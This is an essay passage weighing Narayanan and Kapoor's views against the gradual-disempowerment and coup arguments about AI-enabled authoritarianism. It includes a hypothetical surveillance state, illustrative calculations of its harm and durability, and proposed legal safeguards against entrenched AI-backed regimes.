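The disempowerment and coup arguments both depend on AI being able to replace people whose cooperation rulers now need. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary, because displaced workers will move to new tasks, such as controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that displaced workers found new tasks in the past because earlier machines did narrow jobs, such as weaving or arithmetic, and that AI may be able to do the new tasks too.

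Even if AI systems still need people to run them, most people could lose their leverage over a ruler. Suppose a security agency replaces 10,000 officers with AI and 50 supervisors. The agency can't function without the supervisors, so Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that people still control the system. But a ruler can find 50 loyal people much more easily than 10,000, and can pay them well enough to stay loyal.

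The coup argument assumes much less automation than the argument about gradual disempowerment. A coup might require AI to replace only part of an army and a few ministries. People in general would lose their economic importance only if AI replaced most workers across the economy, including in the new jobs Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The economy-wide evidence so far mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since studies have found limited effects on employment and pay. The evidence on policing is less reassuring, because Chinese police forces hired fewer people after buying facial recognition. Neither finding shows what more capable systems will do. To settle the question, researchers would need to track how many people a government must rely on to collect taxes, make arrests and fight, as well as how many people have jobs.

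### A surveillance state that nobody can remove

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the eleven harms, including enabling authoritarianism, as less than catastrophic. It is hard to say whether that description fits a state that represses its people for a very long time without killing many of them.

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, the government uses AI to read messages, track people's movements and arrest organisers before a protest begins. The economy works reasonably well, and most people are safe if they keep quiet. The police are few and loyal, the courts obey the government, and no election can change it.

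The surveillance state could do as much harm as a deadly disaster if it lasted long enough, though it wouldn't count as a catastrophe under a definition that requires suddenness or a huge number of deaths. Suppose a disaster kills a million people who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of 40 million years of life. Suppose also that a year under the surveillance state is worth 10% less than a year of freedom. Its 50 million people would then lose the equivalent of 5 million years of life every year. The state would match the disaster's harm in 8 years and do ten times as much in 80. People will disagree about the 10%, but even at 1% the state would match the disaster in 80 years.

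It is harder to say whether such a state could last. Besides protest, regimes fall because leaders die, their allies quarrel, money runs out or foreign support ends. East Germany had one of the densest surveillance systems in history and still collapsed once the Soviet Union would no longer send troops to save its government. But one family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through a famine and two successions, without advanced AI.

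AI could greatly prolong a regime without making it permanent. If a regime has a 3% chance of falling each year, it has about a 22% chance of surviving for 50 years. If surveillance and automated policing reduced the yearly chance of falling to 0.5%, the chance of surviving for 50 years would rise to about 78%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a modest change in yearly risk could let a regime outlast most of the people living under it.

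"Below catastrophic" is therefore the wrong description of this state. It would not be existential, though, because the rest of humanity could still prosper, shelter refugees and perhaps help bring the regime down. It would be existential if similar governments ruled nearly everywhere and no free country remained to help. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably call that unlikely, but their confidence then depends on the forecast that rulers will keep needing many people's cooperation, not on systemic harms being milder than catastrophes.

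Kapoor and Narayanan's advice to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect is also less useful in this case. Once a government has entrenched itself, the people who would have to change course are the ones everyone else wants to remove, so protections have to be in place earlier. These could include prompt deletion of surveillance data, courts that can halt an entire programme, and a rule that human officers must carry out arrests and may refuse unlawful orders. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to governments restricting what people may build before anyone has demonstrated harm has little force here, because these rules would restrict the government.
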